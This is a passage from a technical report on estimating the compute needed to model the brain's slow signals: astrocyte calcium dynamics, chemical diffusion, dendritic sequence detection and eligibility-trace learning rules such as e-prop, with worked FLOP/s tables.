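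The 3% figure is uncertain. In Lennie's 2003 estimate, neurons' electrical signaling uses about 54% of the cortex's energy, and maintaining the resting voltage of glia uses another 10%. The cortex's grey matter has at most about two glia per neuron, so each glial cell would use at least 9% as much energy as a neuron uses for signaling. This is three times Zhu's ratio, although the two estimates don't measure quite the same things.

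A threefold correction would still leave glia with a small share of the energy. The more serious objection is that the energy is used for something other than computation. In Lennie's breakdown, 28% of the cortex's energy maintains the resting voltage of neurons, 13% restores the ions that cross the membrane because of spikes, and 13% goes to the spikes themselves. All of this energy goes to pumping ions, which a neuron needs to do to send a signal a long way in milliseconds. Astrocytes don't fire spikes and avoid much of this energy use.

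Chemical signaling inside a cell can use much less energy than electrical signaling. A cell often switches a protein on by attaching a phosphate group to it, which uses one molecule of ATP. But chemical signals depend on diffusion, so they are quick only over short distances. Astrocytes' low energy use is therefore good evidence that they don't send many fast messages across the brain, but weak evidence of how many chemical steps take place in their branches. If a chemical step used a hundredth of the energy of the electrical step it replaced, 3% of a neuron's energy would be enough for three times as many steps.

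A computer needs as many FLOPs to update a calcium level as to update a voltage, so the energy ratio is only a loose guide to the FLOP/s that glia need.

### A memory inside the astrocyte

Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2023), in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, propose that the branches of an astrocyte could store memories. An associative memory is a network that, given part of a stored pattern, settles into the whole pattern. A Hopfield network, the standard version, stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between neurons.

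Their model adds one astrocyte to a group of N neurons that all connect to one another, which makes N² synapses. A separate branch of the astrocyte wraps each synapse. The model updates three kinds of number:

- **The voltage of each neuron** decays, and rises with the activity of the other neurons, weighted by the strength of each synapse.
- **The strength of each synapse** decays, and rises with the joint activity of its two neurons and with the calcium in the branch around it.
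- **The calcium in each branch** decays, and rises with the strength of its own synapse and with calcium flowing in from the other branches.

The network stores patterns in the calcium flows between branches. If every branch exchanges calcium with every other, there are N⁴ flow coefficients, each describing how strongly calcium in one branch affects another. Kozachkov and colleagues prove that the network always settles into a stable state if these coefficients have the right symmetry. The number of patterns it can hold grows as N³, compared with N for a Hopfield network.

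They express the advantage as patterns per "compute unit", meaning per neuron, synapse or astrocyte branch. There are about N² units, so the number of patterns per unit grows in proportion to N. But this count leaves out the coefficients, and most of the arithmetic involves them. Each of the N² branches multiplies and adds N² incoming flows, so an update takes about 2N⁴ FLOPs, compared with about 2N² for a Hopfield network. The table gives both FLOP counts for 100 neurons. Its pattern counts follow the growth rates and ignore constant factors.

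| | Hopfield network | Neurons plus one astrocyte |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 | 100 |
| Patterns stored, roughly | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Coefficients that hold them | 1e4 | 1e8 |
| FLOPs per update | 2e4 | 2e8 |
| FLOPs per update for each pattern | 200 | 200 |

So the astrocyte stores 10,000 times as many patterns, but simulating it takes 10,000 times as much arithmetic. Similarly, Kozachkov and colleagues reason that a network needs about one parameter for each bit it stores, so if branches don't exchange calcium, the capacity drops to that of an ordinary network.

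A model with much less detail can still be useful. If all the coefficients are equal, a program can add up the calcium from all the branches once and give every branch the same total. For 100 neurons, that takes about 10,000 additions instead of 2e8 FLOPs. Kozachkov and colleagues show that in this case the network approximates self-attention, the operation that transformers, the models behind current chatbots, use to combine information from different words. A single number shared across the whole astrocyte (the broadcast case) could therefore support interesting computation with few operations.

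The proposal is a mathematical model, and nobody has shown that astrocytes store memories this way. In one simulation, the network stored 25 small images, and the four retrievals that the paper reports were all correct. In another, after training, it filled in pictures with about 40% of their pixels hidden. These tests show that recall works but not that capacity grows as N³. If the model is right, blocking the movement of calcium within astrocytes should impair recall, which experiments can test. The model also assumes that an astrocyte can tune the flow between each pair of its branches separately, which Kozachkov and colleagues leave for future experiments to check.

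Applied to a whole human brain, the fully connected version would need an implausible amount of computation. The estimate of two million synapses for one human astrocyte can't be the average. The brain has at least 2e10 astrocytes and at most 1e15 synapses, and astrocytes' territories barely overlap, so the average is at most about 50,000. If a cell had one branch for each of 50,000 synapses, and each branch had its own link to all the others, the cell would need 2.5e9 coefficients. Updating every astrocyte in the brain once would then take 1e20 FLOPs. At one update per second, astrocytes alone would need 100,000 times Carlsmith's preferred value for the brain.

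It would also require cells to build and maintain 50,000 stored numbers for every synapse in the brain, which seems very unlikely. If each branch exchanged calcium with only ten neighbours, computing the flows would take about 2e16 FLOPs per update, and the network would hold about ten times as many patterns as one without an astrocyte. This is more biologically plausible but still takes a lot of computation, because the model keeps a separate number for every synapse.

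### How much compute astrocytes might need

The amount of computation needed to model astrocytes depends mostly on the number of cells, the number of calcium domains in each cell, and how often each domain changes. A domain is a part of the cell whose calcium level can rise and fall separately from the rest.

The number of cells is the best known. At 20 to 40 percent of roughly 1e11 glia, there are probably 2e10 to 4e10 astrocytes.

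The rate of calcium events in astrocytes is uncertain by a factor of ten or more. *Dysregulation of astrocytic Ca2+ signaling and gliotransmitter release in mouse models* reports 0.77 events per minute, or one every 78 seconds, in 87 astrocytes from brain slices. The mice had a disease that raises the rate, so healthy astrocytes in similar slices would have fewer events. But drugs had blocked signaling between neurons, and the rate may be much higher in an active brain. Calcium activity also varies by location. *Cortical Layer 1 and Layer 2/3 Astrocytes Exhibit Distinct Calcium Dynamics* (Takata and Hirase, 2008) reports nearly twice as much in the outermost layer of the rat cortex as in the layers just beneath it.

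An astrocyte could have anywhere from one domain to about 50,000, which would be one per synapse. Rodent experiments may underestimate the number in people, since human astrocytes are about three times as wide as rodent ones and have ten times as many main branches.

The table assumes 2e10 astrocytes. The third column assumes that every domain is updated ten times a second, roughly the average rate if a tenth of the domains are fast, at 10 FLOPs per update. The last column counts computation only when an event occurs. It uses the slice rate for each domain and allows 100 FLOPs per event to start it, calculate its decay and work out its effect.

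| Domains per astrocyte | Variables in the brain | FLOP/s with regular updates | FLOP/s with updates at events only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2e10 | 2e12 | 3e10 |
| 100 | 2e12 | 2e14 | 3e12 |
| 1,000 | 2e13 | 2e15 | 3e13 |
| 50,000 (one per synapse) | 1e15 | 1e17 | 1e15 |

Doubling the number of astrocytes would double the values in the first three rows but not the last row, where the number of synapses sets the limit. The last column is probably too high for many domains if the slice study's rate describes the whole cell, and too low if the imaging missed small events.

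The event column also leaves out the computation needed to decide when an event happens. For domains that respond to single synapses, a model might add every arriving spike to a running total for the domain. That takes one FLOP per spike through a synapse, or 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s, as much as the simplest model of the synapses themselves. A whole-cell signal takes far less computation because the model can use the average firing of nearby neurons.

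Most of the evidence about behaviour fits the first row. In the zebrafish, and at the hippocampal synapses that noradrenaline weakens, the effect depends on calcium rising through much or all of the cell. Local events are real, but it is much less clear how many of them change what neurons do. With regular updates, astrocytes would take 1e15 FLOP/s at about 500 domains per cell. The calcium pump in the fish removed most of the large rises and spared local events. The reverse experiment, suppressing local events and sparing the large rises, would help settle which row is right.

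## How many slow variables would make them expensive?

If a model updates each calcium domain ten times a second, simulating astrocytes takes 1e15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's preferred value for the whole brain, at about 500 domains per cell. Every slow signal has a threshold like this, found by dividing the whole-brain budget by the number of places where the model keeps a separate value. At the threshold, the slow signal doubles the estimate for the whole brain.

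### The budget for one neuron and one synapse

The table divides 1e15 FLOP/s among different parts of the brain.

| A separate value for each | Number in the brain | Budget for each (FLOP/s) | Updates per second at 10 FLOPs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic millimetre of tissue | 1e6 | 1e9 | 1e8 |
| Astrocyte | 2e10 | 5e4 | 5,000 |
| Neuron | 1e11 | 1e4 | 1,000 |
| Synapse | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 |

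A model has room for 100 slow chemical variables per neuron, each updated ten times a second. But a synapse gets only 1 to 10 FLOP/s, so a single variable updated once a second at 10 FLOPs per update would use one to ten times that amount.

If every synapse had a variable updated once a second, the updates would be at least as frequent as the spikes, which reach each synapse every 1 to 10 seconds on average. The baseline counts FLOPs at a synapse only when a spike arrives, and it assumes 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second. The variables would add 1e14 to 1e15 updates per second. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second, there would be about six updates for every spike.

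Slowness therefore saves much compute at a synapse only if the variable changes over minutes or longer. A variable that changes over an hour might need one update a minute, which would take 1.7e13 to 1.7e14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 2 to 17 percent of the budget. If the variable simply decays, the program can wait to update it until a spike arrives, but 10 FLOPs per spike is still ten times what the simplest model uses to transmit the spike.

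These thresholds depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 1e17 FLOP/s, a model could use 100 to 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse on slow variables before they doubled the total. With a baseline of 1e13 FLOP/s, it could make only one 10-FLOP update per synapse every 2 to 17 minutes before reaching that limit.

### Thirty variables at one synapse

Models with many slow variables at each synapse already exist. Carlsmith describes a 2016 model by Benna and Fusi in which the variables at a synapse influence one another on several timescales. When synapses change easily, new learning overwrites old, and a mixture of fast and slow variables may prevent this while still letting the network learn. When Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 variables per synapse to an artificial network in 2018, the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run. Carlsmith is unsure of the details, and he estimates that such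 models need 2 to 30 times the FLOPs of a model with one number per synapse.

If every human synapse had 30 such variables, and a model updated each once a second at 5 FLOPs per update, the updates would take 1.5e16 to 1.5e17 FLOP/s. But if each variable changes half as fast as the one before it, the second needs an update only every two seconds and the third every four, so all 30 together need fewer than two updates a second. The total then falls fifteenfold, to between 1e15 and 1e16 FLOP/s, which is still at least Carlsmith's preferred value for the whole brain.

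Marblestone's more general worry is that slow processes such as neuropeptide signaling could add up. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he mentions their number, possible states and interactions. Interactions can add the most computation. If each of 30 variables at a synapse affected all the others, there would be 870 influences to calculate. Updating them once a second at two FLOPs each would take 1.7e17 to 1.7e18 FLOP/s across the brain. A chain in which each variable affects only its neighbours would take far less.

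Marblestone doubts that synapses are this elaborate, because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and each is partly random. He was discussing the FLOPs needed for each spike, but his reasoning also applies to slow processes.

### Counting molecules

Some estimates are based on counts of molecules rather than synapses. According to *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (Thagard, 2002), a typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules of roughly 10,000 kinds. Receptors on the cell's surface bind molecules and set off reactions inside the cell, in which one enzyme can activate hundreds of molecules at the next stage. Thagard also cites a proof that chemical reactions can, in principle, carry out any computation that a digital computer can.

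If each of the brain's 1e11 neurons contains a billion proteins, the brain's neurons contain 1e20 in total. A computer running at 1e15 FLOP/s could perform one FLOP per protein every 28 hours. Reports of Thagard's estimate for the whole brain range from 1e21 calculations per second to 1e23 FLOP/s, the figure Sandberg and Bostrom list. They attribute the higher figure to a count of 1e17 proteins, a thousandth of the number that a billion per neuron implies. That works out to a million operations per second for each protein, although Thagard describes some chemical signaling at synapses as taking seconds.

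If we measured computing power by counting proteins, the liver would be a powerful computer too. Liver cells are full of proteins, and Thagard himself uses the example of their response to adrenaline, which makes them release glucose into the blood. He says he isn't suggesting that the liver has mental properties. So the count shows how much chemistry there is, but it takes a further argument to show how much of it a model of thought needs. Thagard also compares models to maps, whose useful level of detail depends on the purpose, and doesn't want molecular models to replace simpler ones.

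According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla, who models chemical signaling inside neurons, suggests a much lower figure of about 1e6 chemical computations per second for each neuron. *Molecular computation in neurons* (Bhalla, 2014) describes an enormous and largely hidden layer of chemical computation, with timescales from milliseconds to hours. Among other things, this layer selects which patterns of input a neuron should remember.

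If each neuron performed a million chemical computations per second, at one FLOP each, 1e11 neurons would need 1e17 FLOP/s. That is 100 times Carlsmith's preferred value and about the same as running the Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, each synapse would have to perform 100 to 1,000 computations per second. If each chemical step takes about a second, hundreds of steps would have to run in parallel at each synapse. The conversion to FLOPs is a guess, since one chemical step could take many FLOPs to simulate, or one simple formula could replace thousands of steps.

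Sandberg and Bostrom go further and estimate the compute needed to emulate the brain's chemistry explicitly. The table gives their figures. For the levels of emulation that include chemistry, the last column shows the compute needed if every variable were updated only once per second, still at 1,000 FLOPs per update.

| Level of detail | Variables or connections | Updates per second | Their estimate (FLOP/s) | With one update per second |
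|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 1e13 | 100 | 1e15 | |
| Individual spiking neurons | 1e15 | 1,000 | 1e18 | |
| Electrical activity in parts of neurons | 1e16 | 10,000 | 1e22 | |
| Small molecules (the metabolome) | 1e18 | 10,000 | 1e25 | 1e21 |
| Proteins (the proteome) | 1e19 | 10,000 | 1e26 | 1e22 |
| States of protein complexes | 1e20 | 10,000 | 1e27 | 1e23 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 1e21 | 1e6 | 1e30 | 1e24 |

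The figures are rough. The row for spiking neurons should come to 1e19 with the 10 FLOPs per connection that Sandberg and Bostrom assume. The chemical rows are also based on updating every chemical at least 10,000 times a second, even those that change slowly.

Correcting this doesn't reduce the computation for the chemistry enough. The row for small molecules covers 100 of them in each of 1e16 compartments, or 100,000 compartments per neuron. Updating them once per second cuts the computation by a factor of 10,000 but leaves it a million times larger than Carlsmith's preferred value of 1e15 FLOP/s. With 10 FLOPs per update instead of 1,000, it would still be 1e19 FLOP/s. Staying within 1e15 FLOP/s would allow each variable only one FLOP every 17 minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom also allow a million terabytes of memory for the small molecules, compared with 8,000 for the spiking network.

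### How fine a grid?

Chemistry needs so many variables partly because concentrations differ from place to place. Diffusion is a good test case because the calculation is short.

A model of one substance spreading through the fluid between cells could divide the brain into cubes with sides of *h* micrometres and store one concentration for each. *Interfacing Neural Network Components and Nucleic Acids* gives the brain's volume as 1.2 litres, or 1.2e15 cubic micrometres, so there would be 1.2e15 / *h*³ cubes. We assume an effective diffusion rate of 300 square micrometres per second, which allows for the substance's detours around cells.

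In each time step, a cube passes a fraction of its contents to each of its six neighbours. The fraction is the diffusion rate times the length of the step, divided by *h*². If the six fractions add up to more than 1, the cube gives away more than it holds. Concentrations can then turn negative, and the errors grow until the results are useless. To avoid this, the model needs at least 6 × 300 / *h*² steps per second. At 10 FLOPs per cube per step:

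FLOP/s = 10 × (1.2e15 / *h*³) × (1,800 / *h*²) ≈ 2.2e19 / *h*⁵

| Side of each cube | Cubes | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 micrometres | 1.2e9 | 0.18 | 2e9 |
| 10 micrometres | 1.2e12 | 18 | 2e14 |
| 1 micrometre | 1.2e15 | 1,800 | 2e19 |

The compute grows with the fifth power of the resolution. Making the cubes ten times narrower gives a thousand times as many, and the substance crosses each one in a hundredth of the time, so the model also needs a hundred times as many steps. The figure in the top row is too low in practice because neurons release chemicals more often than once every five seconds. At the 100 updates per second assumed earlier for modulators, it would be about 1e12.

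Modelling one substance reaches the limit of 1e15 FLOP/s when the cubes are about 7 micrometres wide. Modelling 100 substances reaches it when the cubes are about 18 micrometres wide. The number of substances therefore matters less than how finely a model has to map them, since a grid three times finer takes 243 times the compute.

An implicit method, which solves for all the cubes together, can reduce the computation because it stays stable with much longer time steps, though each step takes more FLOPs. But a 1-micrometre grid has so many cubes that updating each one just once per second, at only 10 FLOPs per update, would still take 1.2e16 FLOP/s.

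Most of those cubes would hold almost the same number as their neighbours. At the assumed diffusion rate, a ripple in concentration that repeats every 2 micrometres loses about two thirds of its height in 0.3 milliseconds. Fine detail survives only next to a site that has just released something, so a model could use a coarse grid for the background and a formula for the brief peak around each release. For dopamine in the striatum, for example, updating every release site whenever a spike arrives takes about 2e13 FLOP/s, while a 1-micrometre grid of the same region would take 1.8e17.

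### Slow chemistry that detects order

Diffusion on its own smooths out local differences, but chemical reactions can amplify them. Bhalla (2017), in *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry*, simulated a stretch of dendrite that receives inputs at five points, one after another. Inputs could arrive in this order when a rat runs along a track and groups of neurons that respond to successive places fire in turn.

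The simplest versions had two chemicals, one of which inhibited the other. Calcium entered at each of the five points, and Bhalla compared the total response for all 120 possible orders. In the best version, an input started a chemical wave that moved along the dendrite, and the response grew if the next input arrived just as the wave reached its location. Only the perfect forward and backward sequences produced a large response. A version with simple negative feedback didn't distinguish between orders.

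Bhalla then added the chemistry to detailed neuron models based on rat data, and these models also recognised sequences. He predicts that each recognition zone occupies 5 to 30 micrometres of dendrite and responds to intervals of 0.2 to 5 seconds. This slow signal is local rather than broadcast, and one neuron could have many such zones.

Suppose that 1e10 neurons have 10 millimetres of dendrite each, and that a model tracks two chemical levels for every micrometre. Updating each level ten times per second at 10 FLOPs per update would take 2e16 FLOP/s, or 20 times Carlsmith's preferred value. A simpler program might reproduce the useful part of the chemistry by checking, whenever a spike arrived, how long ago the neighbouring synapses had received one. If each check took 20 FLOPs, and each neuron had 10,000 synapses receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the total would be 2e14 to 2e15 FLOP/s.

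These simulations don't show that real neurons detect sequences this way. Changing some reaction rates by more than about 20% also spoiled the effect in the simple models, which Bhalla had not tried to make robust.

### Many variables, few that matter

The sequence detector illustrates the main reply to these large numbers, which is that capturing what a mechanism contributes to a task can take less computation than simulating the mechanism. Marblestone separates the FLOP/s needed to capture everything a brain does, including keeping its cells alive and stable, from the FLOP/s needed to capture what matters to computation. If thousands of variables rise and fall together, or affect nothing outside the cell, a model can replace them with a few.

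His example comes from Marder's crustacean circuit, where very different settings can produce similar rhythms. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he says that the activity of particular genes in equivalent neurons differs a lot from one crab to another, but the levels are correlated within each crab. This suggests that much of the molecular machinery exists to ensure that cells find a combination that works. A modeller could then use that combination and leave out the machinery that finds it.

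However, gene activity in the crabs mostly determines fixed settings, such as how many channels of each kind a neuron has, so the example doesn't show that a model can ignore chemical levels that change while the circuit is running.

*Volterra representation enables modeling of complex synaptic nonlinear dynamics in large-scale simulations* compares a detailed model of a synapse's chemical reactions with a simpler one that only reproduces the relation between the synapse's inputs and outputs. In one test, the detailed model took about 40,000 steps and the simpler one about 400. The simpler model ran about 150 times faster with 10 synapses and about 50 times faster with 1,000. If Bhalla's figure of 1e17 FLOP/s for chemistry shrank by the same factors, it would fall to between 7e14 and 2e15. This is only an illustration, because running time doesn't measure FLOPs and the slow chemistry of learning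 may not simplify as well as synaptic transmission.

A simpler model can also need a lot of compute. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to imitate a detailed model of a cortical neuron, and in their tests it ran about 2,000 times faster than the original. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would still take about 1e21 FLOP/s.

Some experts Carlsmith consulted argued that a neuron's computation is simple because little information passes through it. By his rough figures, a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send about 10. However complex its chemistry, most of what happens inside can affect other neurons only through those 10 bits. Carlsmith thinks this may be a good argument, but he points out that a small output alone doesn't prove that little computation went into it. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers,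 but factoring one 800-bit number took about 900 years of processor time, even though both the question and the answer are short.

*Cellular computation and cognition* takes the opposite view to Marblestone's. It argues that an adequate account of neural computation must include biochemical and genetic processing inside cells, and that such an account differs radically from artificial neural networks. This is a reason to doubt that a model of spikes and synaptic weights is complete, but it doesn't settle how many variables a complete model would need. A cell could process information chemically and still have an effect that a few numbers can describe.

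### What would show that variables are redundant?

Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying it until noticeable differences appear. If a model with 10 slow variables per neuron behaved like one with 10,000, the extra variables would be redundant. It would be best to start with small circuits, since the detailed model also has to be run for comparison.

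Agreement with the detailed model proves little if that model is wrong. The modeller also has to decide which differences matter, and Marder told Carlsmith's project that this requires knowing what the circuit is doing, which neuroscientists don't know for most parts of the brain. For slow variables, the comparison also has to run for a long time, because two models could agree for a minute and diverge over a day of learning.

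Experiments on animals can avoid some of these problems. Researchers could hold a chemical at its normal average level so that it no longer varies across space or time. If the animal then behaves and learns normally, a model needs only the average, even if removing the chemical would be disastrous. Carlsson's rabbits, which moved again without well-timed dopamine release, came close to such a test for movement. To test learning, the experiment would have to continue while the animal learned something new.

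Bhalla's proposal needs a more local test. In an earlier experiment that he cites, researchers used light to release glutamate at successive points along a dendrite over about 40 milliseconds. When the sequence ran towards the cell body, the voltage there rose about 40% more than when it ran outwards. Repeating the experiment with gaps of about a second between points would show whether slow chemistry also responds to order. Researchers would have to compare ordered with scrambled sequences, because Bhalla's simple models respond equally to forward and backward ones. If slow chemistry did respond to order in a dish, that would rule out replacing the whole dendrite with one average. It is harder to establish whether the effect matters to an animal, because researchers would need to know which patterns of input its dendrites receive. In 2020, the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith's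 project that there was no reliable way to measure how a neuron turns such patterns into output.

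## Can a slow effect depend on fast computation?

A synapse may take minutes to strengthen, but whether it does can depend on spikes a few milliseconds apart. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone suggests that slow processes could need a lot of compute for this reason, because a synapse might have to do fast calculations to set a "flag" that has no effect until much later. Marder has a different worry, that slow and fast processes affect each other so much that a model can't handle them separately.

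### How a synapse waits for a reward

Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the sight of the person who fed them. The food came after the person appeared, and many other neurons fired in between, so it isn't obvious how the brain identifies which synapses to credit. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System* describes a brute-force solution that records every spike and searches the record when a reward arrives.

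An eligibility trace replaces that record with one decaying number at each synapse. In a three-factor learning rule, the synapse changes only if the sending and receiving neurons were both active and a third signal, often dopamine, arrives while the trace lasts. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, suggest that neurons keep such traces in molecules, for example as calcium ions or the activated enzyme CaMKII.

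A simple version has two equations:

new trace = decay factor × old trace + coincidence

weight change = learning rate × dopamine × trace

The coincidence is a number that is above zero when the two neurons are active together. Suppose a coincidence sets the trace to 1 and the trace has a time constant of one second, which gives a decay factor of 0.999 per 1-millisecond step. If a brief dopamine pulse of size 1 arrives half a second later, the trace is 0.61, and a learning rate of 0.1 gives a weight change of 0.061. If the pulse arrives after two seconds, the trace is 0.135 and the weight change is 0.0135.

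### Updating the trace only when something happens

A clock-driven program updates every trace 1,000 times a second, using one multiplication for the decay and one addition for the coincidence each time. For 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the total is 2e17 to 2e18 FLOP/s, at least 200 times Carlsmith's preferred value for the whole brain. This figure is the same even if the dopamine is slow and the weight hardly ever changes.

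Because the trace only decays between spikes, an event-driven program can wait until a spike arrives and then apply all the decay in one step. After a gap of 300 milliseconds, it multiplies the trace by 0.74. Each update takes about five FLOPs: two to turn the elapsed time into a position in a table of decay factors, one to apply the decay, and two to scale and add the new coincidence. At 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second, the total is 5e13 to 5e15 FLOP/s.

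The receiving neuron's spikes can also complete a coincidence. Each of these spikes must be handled at every one of the neuron's synapses, so they produce as many events as arriving spikes do. Handling both kinds of event takes 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

A program doesn't have to visit every synapse in a region at every burst of dopamine. A synapse's weight has no effect until the next spike arrives, so the program can wait until then to calculate how the dopamine changed the weight. Because every trace in the region decays at the same rate between spikes, the program can keep one running total of the dopamine, weighted by the decay, and multiply the relevant part of that total by each synapse's own trace.

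The shortcut works only if many synapses have the same dopamine level. If the level differed at each of the roughly 4e11 release sites estimated for a human striatum, the program would need a separate total for each site. Updating every total 100 times per second, at 5 FLOPs per update, would take 2e14 FLOP/s, which is substantial for one region but far below the clock-driven figure.

Spike times alone may be enough for some difficult learning. *A Learning Theory for Reward-Modulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity with Application to Biofeedback* analyses an experiment in which monkeys were rewarded based on the firing rate of one neuron, though their brains had no direct way to identify which one. In the theory, the long-term change at a synapse depends only on how pairs of spikes in its two neurons correlate with reward. This can in principle explain the monkeys' success. The analysis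 makes simplifying assumptions, but its predictions matched simulations of fairly complex networks quite well.

### When the trace depends on voltage

The event-driven method is harder to use if the trace depends on something that changes between spikes. In e-prop, the learning rule that Bellec and colleagues propose, the trace depends on the receiving neuron's voltage. The rule's coincidence term estimates how much a slightly stronger synapse would have affected the neuron's firing. The term is largest when the voltage is at the firing threshold and shrinks as the voltage moves away. The voltage changes at every step, so the program can't calculate what happened between spikes from the elapsed time alone.

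E-prop can train networks to do difficult tasks. The standard method, backpropagation through time, stores the state of every neuron during a task, then works backwards through the record, which a brain is unlikely to do. E-prop works forwards, multiplying each trace by a learning signal that measures the network's current error. Bellec and colleagues found that it learned more slowly than the standard method but recognised speech sounds almost as well. A network trained with a version that learns from rewards also matched conventional offline methods at an Atari fishing game.

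In one test, modelled on an experiment with rodents, a simulated animal ran along a track, saw cues on its left and right, and had to turn towards the side that had more. Each trial lasted 2,250 milliseconds, and the learning signal was zero until the last 150, long after the cues. Networks learned the task only if some of their neurons had a threshold that rose after each spike and recovered slowly. This threshold gave the traces a slow component, which preserved information about the cues until the learning signal arrived.

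For these adapting neurons, the e-prop equations take about 10 FLOPs per synapse per step. Applying them to the whole brain in 1-millisecond steps would take 1e18 to 1e19 FLOP/s. Bellec and colleagues note that the compute for e-prop grows in proportion to the number of synapses, as does the compute for running the network. That comparison is fair for a program that visits every synapse at every step, which an event-driven program does not do.

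Stapmanns, Hahne and colleagues (2020), in *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules*, analyse how much of this work a program can avoid. Take a neuron with 10,000 synapses, each of which receives one spike per second, and steps of 1 millisecond:

- **Visiting every synapse at every step** takes 10 million visits and 10 million weight calculations per second.
- **Visiting a synapse only when a spike arrives** takes 10,000 visits but still 10 million calculations, because each synapse has to work through all the voltages since its last spike.
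- **Sharing the calculation** takes 1,000 weight calculations, one per step for the whole neuron.

Sharing is possible when the sending neuron's contribution only decays between spikes. The weight change is then a number specific to the synapse multiplied by a sum that depends only on the receiving neuron, so the neuron can compute that sum once for all its synapses. In Stapmanns and colleagues' version, the neuron must also update a list of partial sums, which can take millions of smaller operations. A program could avoid most of these if each synapse stored the neuron's running total when a spike last arrived and subtracted it from the current total.

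The simplest form of e-prop, without adapting thresholds, can be split in this way. The neuron's part takes about 10 FLOPs per millisecond, or 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The synapses add about 5 FLOPs per spike, so the total is 1e15 to 6e15 FLOP/s. With adapting neurons, the receiving neuron's voltage changes the slow component of every trace at every step. The change is the same for all of a neuron's synapses, so they may still be able to share some of the computation, but the program would be more complicated.

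Modeling real synapses may not require this much detail. Stapmanns and colleagues also discuss the Clopath rule, which accounts for effects of spike frequency that simple spike-timing rules miss. It strengthens synapses only around the receiving neuron's spikes, when the voltage is high, so a program can skip the rest of the voltage record. If each of these periods lasted 5 milliseconds and took 10 FLOPs per synapse per millisecond, the whole brain would need 5e14 to 5e16 FLOP/s, even without sharing work between synapses.

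| Learning rule | When the program computes | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Trace based on spike times | Every millisecond | 2e17 to 2e18 |
| Trace based on spike times | When either neuron fires | 1e14 to 1e16 |
| Voltage matters only near the receiving neuron's spikes | Near those spikes | 5e14 to 5e16 |
| E-prop, simple neurons | Every millisecond for neurons, at spikes for synapses | 1e15 to 6e15 |
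| E-prop, adapting neurons | Every millisecond | 1e18 to 1e19 |

Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs for learning each time a spike passes through a synapse. This comes to as much as 1e17 FLOP/s, which is enough for every row except the first and the last. Carlsmith thinks the most obvious way to get a higher figure for learning is to base the estimate on something other than spikes, such as time steps at each synapse.

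Event-driven e-prop already runs in large networks. Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025), in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*, update neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrives. They explain the choice with typical numbers from the cortex. A synapse might receive about three spikes per second, so a simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps takes more than 3,000 steps between spikes, whereas a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives a spike about every 0.03 milliseconds.

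Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues' program learned to recognise handwritten digits, and it ran networks of up to 2 million neurons. In the largest runs, the neurons fired at random regardless of their inputs, so those runs tested only speed. The program still does some of the work, because each synapse goes back through a stored history of its neuron when a spike arrives. But several simplifications did no harm. Differently shaped voltage terms performed about equally well, and in one task the network learned better after they removed a filter from the trace. If the exact form matters this little, sampling the voltage less often might work too. Stapmanns and colleagues report that sparse sampling brought the running time of one voltage-based rule close to that of ordinary spike-timing rules.

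### Neuromodulators as the learning signal

In e-prop, each neuron needs its own learning signal, so the slow, broadcast part of the rule isn't a single number. *Single-cell transcriptomic evidence for dense intracortical neuropeptide networks* (Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports dozens of peptide networks in the cortex and suggests that they might help the brain assign credit to synapses. In 2021, Liu, Smith and colleagues tried a related idea in a simulated spiking network by adding local neuromodulators to e-prop. The neuromodulators' effects depended on the types of the cells involved, not on individual synapses.

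*Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment* (Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that improved learning in networks where few neurons receive direct feedback about errors. The modulators in that model still follow the network's wiring exactly, so a program would have to add up contributions over connections. At one addition per connection, that takes 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s if it happens every millisecond, or 1e15 to 1e16 if ten times a second is enough.

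Barretto-Bittar and colleagues let the signal spread through space instead. They placed simulated neurons on a grid and sent error signals along only 10% of the possible feedback connections. At each step, part of the signal at each point decayed, and the rest spread evenly over that point and its eight neighbours. Most neurons received their learning signal only by diffusion. Computing the diffusion takes about 10 FLOPs per neuron per step, or 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons with 1-millisecond steps. If ten updates per second were enough, it would take 1e13 FLOP/s.

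Diffusion improved on plain e-prop in all three tasks, including cue counting, but still did worse than backpropagation through time. It made little difference when every neuron received direct feedback. The networks learned about as well when the neurons' positions on the diffusion grid were shuffled so that the signal no longer spread between connected neighbours. This suggests that a coarse learning signal can be good enough, at least for small networks and simple tasks.

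A learning signal can also have one value for each group of neurons, between the extremes of one for the whole brain and one for each neuron. In *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model*, dopamine goes to the whole simulated striatum, while a brief pause in acetylcholine marks the group of neurons responsible for the action just taken. The pause keeps learning about one action from interfering with learning about others, and representing it takes only one more number per group. Synapses still need traces with any of these signals.

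### Synapses that change at several speeds

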